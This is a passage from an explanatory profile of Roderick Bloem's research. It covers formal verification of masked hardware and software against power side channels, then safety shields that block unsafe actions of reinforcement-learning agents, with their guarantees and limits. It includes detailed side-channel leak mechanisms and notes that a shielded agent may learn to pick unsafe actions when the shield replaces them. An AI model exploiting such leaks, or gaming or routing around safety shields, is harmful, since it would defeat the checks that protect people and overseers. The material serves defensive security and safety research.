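The two copies of m cancel in z0 ⊕ z1, and the four products add up to x ∧ y. The brackets matter because if a circuit XORs the two products in z0 first and adds m afterwards, an intermediate wire carries x0 ∧ (y0 ⊕ y1), which is x0 ∧ y. That wire is always 0 when y is 0 and is 1 half of the time when y is 1, so it leaks y. The final result is still correct, so no functional test would find the mistake, and a compiler may well introduce it by reordering the operations as an optimization.

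### Glitches

Even the right order isn't always enough. Signals take different amounts of time to travel through a circuit, so a gate's output may change several times before it settles. These short-lived values, called glitches, also consume power.

Suppose a circuit computes (a ⊕ m) ⊕ b, which replaces the mask b with a new mask m. The result is s ⊕ m, which is safe. In the next clock cycle, the circuit processes another secret bit s′ with new shares and a new mask m′. If m′ arrives a little late, the output wire carries the following values:

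| Moment | Output |
|---|---|
| End of the first cycle | s ⊕ m |
| New shares have arrived, new mask hasn't | s′ ⊕ m |
| End of the second cycle | s′ ⊕ m′ |

The mask stays the same between the first two moments, so the wire flips exactly when s and s′ differ. An attacker who can see whether it flips learns whether the two secret bits differ, which the settled values would never have revealed. A register after the first XOR fixes this by holding its output until the next clock tick, so m is already in place when b is XORed in.

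### Proving that a circuit doesn't leak

Before 2018, designers mostly tested masked hardware by measuring it. If they found no leak, they couldn't tell whether the circuit was secure or they needed better equipment. *Formal Verification of Masked Hardware Implementations in the Presence of Glitches* (2018), by Bloem, Groß, Rinat Iusupov, Bettina Könighofer, Mangard and Winter, presented a method that proves security directly from the list of gates and wires. The method uses a standard model in which the attacker can watch d wires for as long as they like. A circuit is secure to order d if no combination of the values on those wires depends statistically on a secret.

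The method uses Fourier expansions of Boolean functions. If true is written as −1 and false as 1, XOR becomes multiplication, and every Boolean function becomes a polynomial. For example,

x ∧ y = ½ + ½x + ½y − ½xy.

A nonzero coefficient means a correlation, so this AND correlates with x, with y and with x ⊕ y. A wire leaks if some nonzero term contains a secret but no mask.

Exact polynomials can grow exponentially, so the method records only which terms might be nonzero. It represents each term as a set of variables. At an XOR gate, every set from one input combines with every set from the other, and variables that occur in both cancel. At an AND gate, the output gets the same combinations, plus every set from either input and the empty set. To allow for glitches, the method treats XOR gates like AND gates until the signal reaches a register, which amounts to letting the attacker replace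 those gates with any others.

In the circuit above, input a has the set {s, b} because a = s ⊕ b. The other inputs have {m} and {b}.

| Case | After the first XOR | At the output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No glitches | {s, b, m} | {s, m} | secure |
| Glitches | ∅, {s, b}, {m}, {s, b, m} | eight sets, including {s} | leak |
| Glitches, with register | {s, b, m} | ∅, {b}, {s, m}, {s, b, m} | secure |

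In the second case, {s, b} combines with {b}, which leaves s without a mask. A SAT solver searches for such a set over the whole circuit, using a formula whose size is proportional to the number of gates times the number of variables. The method can raise false alarms, because a term that might be nonzero may be zero, but it can't miss a leak that exists in the model.

The results for circuits meant to withstand an attacker with one probe were:

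| Masked circuit | Without glitches | With glitches | Time with glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trichina AND | leak | leak | under 3 seconds |
| ISW AND | secure | leak | under 3 seconds |
| DOM AND | secure | secure | under 3 seconds |
| DOM AES S-box | secure | secure | 5 to 10 hours per secret bit |

The S-box is the nonlinear step of AES and the hardest part to mask. Its eight secret bits can be checked in parallel, so the whole proof took about ten hours. The Trichina gate is secure in theory if one ignores glitches, but the design software had changed the order of its XORs, another case of the bracket problem. The number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of probes. Bloem and colleagues proved the DOM AND secure up to order four, which took about seven minutes, and an S-box of the hash function Keccak secure up to order three.

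This first version required circuits without feedback loops, which rules out most complete devices. In *COCOALMA*, Hadžić and Bloem (2021) presented a tool for circuits with internal state and applied it to several industrial designs. In their talk, Bloem and colleagues said that industry uses their hardware verifier. But the proof holds only for the exact netlist the tool checked. In later experiments, several designs that had been proved secure as custom chips leaked on reprogrammable chips because the design software had merged logic or moved registers.

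### Software and the processor beneath it

Masked software can also leak because of processor behavior that the programmer doesn't see. The Graz group studied Ibex, a small, open-design 32-bit processor core used in production, and found leaks from three sources.

One leak came from hidden registers. The masked AND above computes x0 ∧ y0 and then x0 ∧ y1. If these are consecutive instructions, the processor may load y0 and then y1 into the same internal register. The power it draws depends on which bits change, and therefore on y0 ⊕ y1 = y. Another leak came from the circuit that selects a register to read. Its address bits don't all switch at the same moment, so two shares can briefly combine there even if the program never combines them. The most surprising leak came from the arithmetic unit. An instruction that only loads a constant may contain bits that the unit interprets as "XOR registers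 1 and 2". If those registers hold two shares of a secret, the unit puts the secret on a wire before the processor discards the result.

The group fixed the first problem in software, by keeping shares of the same secret out of consecutive instructions. For the other two, they changed the hardware so that unused registers and units stay inactive. They could then prove the hardened Ibex secure for particular programs, but each new program or version of the processor needed another proof covering the program and processor together.

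Bloem, Gigerl and colleagues (2022), in *Power Contracts*, split that proof in two. A leakage contract describes what each instruction computes, as a processor manual does, and also what it may leak. For addition it might look like this:

```
ADD(i, j, k):
    p = reg[i];  q = reg[j]
    leak(p, last_p);  leak(q, last_q)
    last_p = p;  last_q = q
    reg[k] = p + q
```

Each leak statement means that an attacker may see the two values together. A programmer can tell from this that two shares of a secret must not appear in the same operand position in consecutive additions.

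The hardware proof shows that everything a gate leaks can be computed from a single leak in the contract. A solver looks for a counterexample, meaning two situations in which the contract's leaks are identical but the gate's differ. The software proof shows that the contract's leaks reveal no secret. Together, the proofs imply that the program is secure on the processor, because an attacker learns nothing from the hardware that they couldn't have worked out from the contract's leaks. Earlier models of processor leakage came from measurements and might have been incomplete. Bloem and colleagues point out that a manufacturer could publish a contract while keeping the design secret.

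The 2022 contracts left out glitches, and the group had to translate the contract by hand for the software check. In 2024, Haring, Hadžić and Bloem removed both limitations in *Closing the Gap*. They wrote the contract in C, used the same file for the hardware and software proofs, and needed no changes to Ibex. The hardware proof took 12.1 hours, compared with 35.5 hours for the 2022 version without glitches. The masked programs they tried had all been written for contracts without glitches, and all were insecure under the new one. After repairs, every program passed.

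They compared the contract check with Coco, the group's earlier tool, which checks a program directly against the processor's gates:

| Masked program | Instructions | Coco | Contract, bit by bit | Contract, whole words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOM AND | 24 | 428 s | 7 s | 1 s |
| Keccak S-box | 424 | 4.9 min | 4.2 min | 1.1 min |
| AES S-box | 3,196 | 4.1 h | 3.8 h | 15.5 min |

For small programs the contract saves a lot of time, because Coco has to process the whole processor on every run. For the AES S-box, most of the gain comes from checking whole words at once, whereas Coco checks individual bits. In a like-for-like comparison, the contract saves only about 0.3 hours, so it would take about 40 programs of this size to recover the 12.1 hours spent on the hardware proof. With whole words it takes four. The stronger argument for contracts is that a program proved secure against one will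 run securely on any processor that satisfies it.

### A faster masked AES

The group both checks and designs masked circuits. In *Efficient and Composable Masked AES S-Box Designs Using Optimized Inverters*, published in the 2025 volume of the hardware security journal TCHES, Hadžić and Bloem (2024) made the masked AES S-box more efficient. Designers build the S-box's core, an inversion in a number system with 256 elements, from multiplications. Each masked multiplication needs extra area, fresh random bits and usually registers to stop glitches, so a long chain of multiplications makes the circuit slow.

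Most implementations follow a design by David Canright that has a longer chain of multiplications than necessary. Hadžić and Bloem found a design with only three multiplications in a row, the fewest possible. Inversion has degree 7 as a function of the input bits, and each multiplication can at most double the degree, so two in a row reach at most degree 4.

They also built a faster masked multiplier and found a safe way to reuse random bits. Their components are composable, so designers can connect them without proving the security of the whole circuit again. *Hardware Private Circuits* had introduced the first such components that stay secure at any order despite glitches, when most published schemes had flaws at high orders. Hadžić and Bloem formally verified all their S-boxes and report that the S-boxes match or beat the best earlier designs in speed, randomness and area.

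### What the model leaves out

Bloem told Könighofer that formal methods can show certain attacks to be impossible "within a given model", and that security experts keep his group grounded because they always think beyond the model. The basic model is too generous to the attacker in allowing unlimited noise-free measurements, but it is also too strict, because the proof may allow the attacker only one signal while a real probe picks up many at once.

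The contracts described here cover power consumption but not timing, and Ibex is much simpler than the processor in a phone or laptop. Other attacks need different models, and Bloem has worked with Jacobs and Yakir Vizel on information leaks through speculative execution, the processor behaviour behind the Spectre attacks that researchers at his institute helped discover. In their 2025 talk, Bloem and colleagues listed other side channels and a full set of compatible compilers, verifiers and processors as future work. The compiler matters because it can undo the programmer's precautions by placing two shares of the same secret in consecutive instructions.

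## Shields for learning agents, with Könighofer and Ehlers

Shielding, Bloem's main example of a good use for synthesis, began as a safeguard for hardware too complex to verify. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Bettina Könighofer, Robert Könighofer and Chao Wang of Virginia Tech proposed attaching a small extra circuit, the shield, to a finished design. The shield reads the design's inputs and outputs and immediately corrects any output that would violate one of a few critical safety properties. Because the synthesis tool handles only those properties, it can succeed where the design is too large to model-check and a full specification is too hard to write. The design can even be a black box from another company.

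Their running example is a traffic light controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The two lights must never both be green, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green can't pass from one road to the other without a phase in which both are red. A shield that always showed red would satisfy all three rules, so they also require minimum interference, which means that the shield changes an output only when it has to. For the first two rules, simple logic is enough. If h and f stand for green on the highway and the farm road, and p for an approaching emergency vehicle, the shield can output

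h′ = ¬p ∧ h, f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f.

The third rule is harder because it depends on the past. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller wrongly turns both lights green. Either "both red" or "farm road green" would be a legal correction, but there is no way to tell which one the controller should have produced, and the choice affects what it may do next. The shield therefore tracks both possibilities and registers a second error only if a later output fits neither. After an error it may deviate from the design for at most k steps. If another error occurs in that period, it stops minimizing its interference and only enforces safety. The tool built this shield in a fraction of a second, with 41 gates and 5 latches. The worst-case time is exponential in the size of the automata for the properties, so the list of properties has to stay short.

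### From circuits to learning

Bettina Könighofer completed her doctorate under Bloem in 2020, led a group on trusted AI at Lamarr Security Research, and joined the TU Graz faculty in 2023, according to the announcement of her lecture *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding* (Könighofer, 2026). She and Bloem brought shields to machine learning with Rüdiger Ehlers, who was then at the University of Bremen and the German research centre DFKI. Ehlers had worked on a related method with Wen and Ufuk Topcu in 2015. It started from a strategy that left several safe choices open and used learning to find the best one, but it didn't work with function approximators such as neural networks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem et al., 2017) removed that restriction. The paper, whose co-authors also included Topcu and Scott Niekum, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018.

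In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly picks an action, receives a reward and observes the new state. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that yields a high total reward. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends on the action and on chance. The agent has to try actions to find out what they do, so it will sometimes try harmful ones. A penalty for crashing takes effect only after a crash, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent won't crash again.

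A shield with absolute guarantees needs to know which next states are possible, but not how likely they are. It treats the environment as an opponent, as in reactive synthesis, and the computation has four steps:

1. Mark all unsafe states, such as collisions.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a response that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.
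4. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions that avoid the marked states whatever the environment does.

This takes time linear in the size of the game graph. Unlike a synthesized circuit, a shield keeps all the winning actions and lets the learner choose among them.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, illustrates the second step with a delivery drone that can fly north or east in a southwest wind. If the drone is directly west of a building, it will hit the building by flying east and may hit it by flying north, because the wind can push the drone diagonally. That cell is therefore dangerous even before any collision, and the shield has to keep the drone from entering it.

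The 2017 paper gives the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres a second, the outflow is at most 1 litre a second, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of full inflow without any outflow would take the level from 94 to 100. This limit follows automatically from solving a game with 602 states.

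### Before or after the agent

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list, so a pre-shield is simple to add to them. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-shield works with almost any learner, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

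Replacing actions complicates learning, though, because the agent receives a reward for something it didn't choose. Alshiekh and colleagues considered either recording a penalty for the blocked action or crediting it with the reward its replacement earned. In the second case the agent may learn to pick unsafe actions, since the shield replaces them with good ones. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

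They tested shields on five tasks, using simple table-based learners for the grids and the tank and neural networks for the car and the video game:

| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 9×9 grid | no crashes, at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | only unshielded agents had negative rewards |
| Robot, 15×9 grid | no crash into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | only one shielded version found the best route |
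| Car circling a block | no crash into a wall | 2 s | unshielded car still crashed at the end, shielded car never did |
| Atari game Seaquest | surface before oxygen runs out, but not needlessly | not given | similar scores, no violations with the shield |
| Water tank | level and valve rules above | under 1 s | both reached the best policy, the shielded agent much sooner |

In the 15×9 grid, the shielded agent that succeeded ranked three actions per step and received no penalties for blocked ones. Shielded agents that received penalties, or chose only one action per step, settled on a worse route, so the feedback an agent gets about a shield's corrections can affect its performance.

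These were small problems, and the researchers gave the shields accurate information. In both grids, the model of the environment was exact. In Seaquest, the agent had only the screen images, while the shield took the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The experiments therefore show that shielding works when the model and its inputs are right, without necessarily slowing learning.

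### Accepting some risk

Absolute safety is often impossible. If there is always some tiny chance that a gust will push the drone into a building, every state is dangerous and the shield has no action left to allow. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, a paper Bloem co-wrote, therefore compared risks. Let v(a) be the probability of an accident if the agent takes action a and then behaves as safely as possible, and let v* be the lowest such value among the available actions. The shield allows a if

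δ · v(a) ≤ v*.

With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows all of them. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. The agent always has at least one action left, but if the safest action carries a 20% risk, a shield with δ = 0.5 also allows actions with a 40% risk.

Jansen and colleagues tested this on Pac-Man and on service robots in a warehouse. Their safety models left out details such as which rewards the agent had already collected, which made them at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full models. Agents with a shield needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn.

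The 2025 article uses an absolute threshold ε and a horizon of h steps instead. Let x(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. It is 1 if s is unsafe. For any other state, x(s, 0) = 0 and

x(s, h) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The shield allows an action if its sum is at most ε. The horizon is finite because even a very small risk, repeated forever, eventually leads to an accident, which would make the shield almost as strict as an absolute one.

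This rule limits the risk of each decision, but not the total. In an example from the article, an agent passes through four states and in each chooses between A, which is safe, and B, which fails with probability 0.1. The total risk must be at most 0.1. In the first state, the shield allows B, because the agent could choose A from then on and the total would be exactly 0.1. If the agent survives, the shield allows B in each later state for the same reason. Könighofer and colleagues note that an agent that always chooses B breaks the requirement. Its total risk, which they don't give, is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

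They accept this weakness because shields that track past risks would restrict an agent for risks it has already survived, and tend to be conservative and hard to compute. This is reasonable if the aim is to limit danger from the current moment onward, but someone who specifies a 10% risk for a whole mission would be unlikely to expect 34%.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no shield of this kind can both keep the total risk within a limit and leave every safe policy unrestricted. Sebastian Junges, a co-author of the 2018 and 2025 papers, also co-wrote this one. In their counterexample, an agent is sent left or right with equal probability. Each side offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the total risk may be at most 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action only on the left is safe, and so is one that takes it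 only on the right. But a shield that allows both policies also allows one that is fatal on both sides, because on the left it has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. Heck and colleagues construct shields that do bound the total risk and become less restrictive as they process more examples of the agent's behaviour, though they may need a great many.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by having the agent commit in advance. The agent starts with a violation budget, the total risk it may take, and before each step it divides what is left among the possible next states. At the fork, it must decide which side gets the budget before chance determines which side it reaches. In the four-step example, the budget is 0.1 and a failure costs 1. Taking B in the first state requires 0.1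 · 1 + 0.9 · v ≤ 0.1, where v is the budget after survival. So v is 0, and only A remains. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this shield allows all safe policies and no others.

### Two drone demonstrations

The 2025 article demonstrates both kinds of shield with a drone that learns to deliver packages on a grid. In the first demonstration, a second drone shares the airspace. The shield treats it as an enemy trying to collide, so the guarantee holds however the second drone behaves. Averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a reward similar to that of the shielded agent, which never collided and learned in a fraction of the time. The faster learning isn't surprising, because the shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone.

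In the second demonstration, wind displaces the drone with a probability of 5%, in a direction that varies from cell to cell. The shields look 20 steps ahead:

| Shield | Route learned | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | shortest and narrowest, close to the buildings | most safety violations |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | between the buildings, slightly farther from them | fastest, highest reward |
| ε = 0 | all the way around | fewest violations, lower final reward |

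Allowing a little risk therefore worked better than either extreme. The best amount depends on the map, and on this one, banning all risk kept the agent from using the gap between the buildings.

### Where the guarantee stops

A shield's guarantee, like a security proof for a masked circuit, holds only within a model. In the 2017 construction, if the real environment does something the model rules out, that counts as a win for the agent and the guarantee lapses. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield can keep a system out of states marked "collision" but can't make a vision system classify an object correctly.

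Shields for partially observable environments allow only actions that are safe given the uncertainty about the exact state. The 2025 article reports that such shields exist for non-trivial examples, although computing good policies in these environments is hard or even undecidable. The shields help with sensor errors that the model includes, but if a camera mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow and the model has no such error, the shield will still fail.

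A related problem is how to obtain the model. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, learn it while the agent trains. Their algorithm treats two situations as alike only if a long stretch of experience supports this, and can then block an action in one that went wrong in the other. It allows untried actions so that the agent can explore. Dynamic shielding greatly reduced accidents in training, but it can't rule them out.

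Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keep a guarantee by sampling each action many times, computing a confidence interval for every transition probability and planning for the worst case inside the intervals. For a single transition, 100 trials without an accident still leave a possible accident probability of up to 3.6% at 95% confidence, so a cautious shield has to assume 3.6%. In their experiments, which used between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state, shields built from simple estimates often missed the required safety level when samples were few. Shields built from the intervals met it, but with little data they were overcautious, and sometimes no shield could meet the requirement. The method needs a simulator or earlier data, and some knowledge of which transitions are possible or how rare they can be. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement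 Learning* (2026) updates the shield during learning instead of fixing it beforehand.

Shields can also leave an agent dependent on them. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, with Bloem among them, studied this with a two-player version of the game Snake. They trained an agent to win by cutting off its opponent, a risky tactic, and then let it play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. Some of the training shields also gave the agent a penalty for each blocked action, in the hope that it would learn what was unsafe:

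| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

Without a shield, the agent that had also trained without one did best. The penalties only partly helped the others, perhaps because they came well before the crash they were meant to prevent. With a shield on, how an agent had trained made little difference. It mattered much more in a simpler version of the experiment, where the agent that had trained with the shield won 96 of 100 games with it on, and the one that had trained without it won 54. In both cases, it makes sense to keep the shield on after training.

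The same study addressed scale. According to the 2025 article, shields can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Computing a shield for every state in advance took about six hours in a similar multi-agent setting with a horizon of 10. The Snake shield analysed only the next crossing while the snake was on its way there, which always took less than a second up to a horizon of 17. However, the time grows exponentially with the horizon, and the analysis is not guaranteed to finish before the agent has to act. Online shielding therefore suits a warehouse robot that can wait at a junction better than a fast-moving car.

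Even a correct shield can be hard to trust, because it is usually a huge table of states and permitted actions. In the NeurIPS paper *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, including Könighofer, replace the table with small decision trees. The first tree shows how risky the current state is, and a second shows which actions are allowed. If the user asks why an action is blocked, a third shows how it could lead to an accident even if the agent behaved as safely as possible afterwards. For a three-lane highway with variable speed, the table had 232,216 entries and a single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. The first-level tree had 57 nodes, and the second-level trees averaged about 45. Rieder and colleagues measured clarity only by tree size and left a study with human users for later. Keeping the trees small also depends partly on users supplying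 helpful concepts, such as the distance to the nearest car.

In his 2024 interview with Könighofer, Bloem said that the learner does most of the work in shielding. The 2025 article raises the questions of how to obtain a reliable model of the world and how to maintain guarantees when that world changes. Neither discusses the risks of more advanced AI or its regulation, so neither shows his views on those topics.
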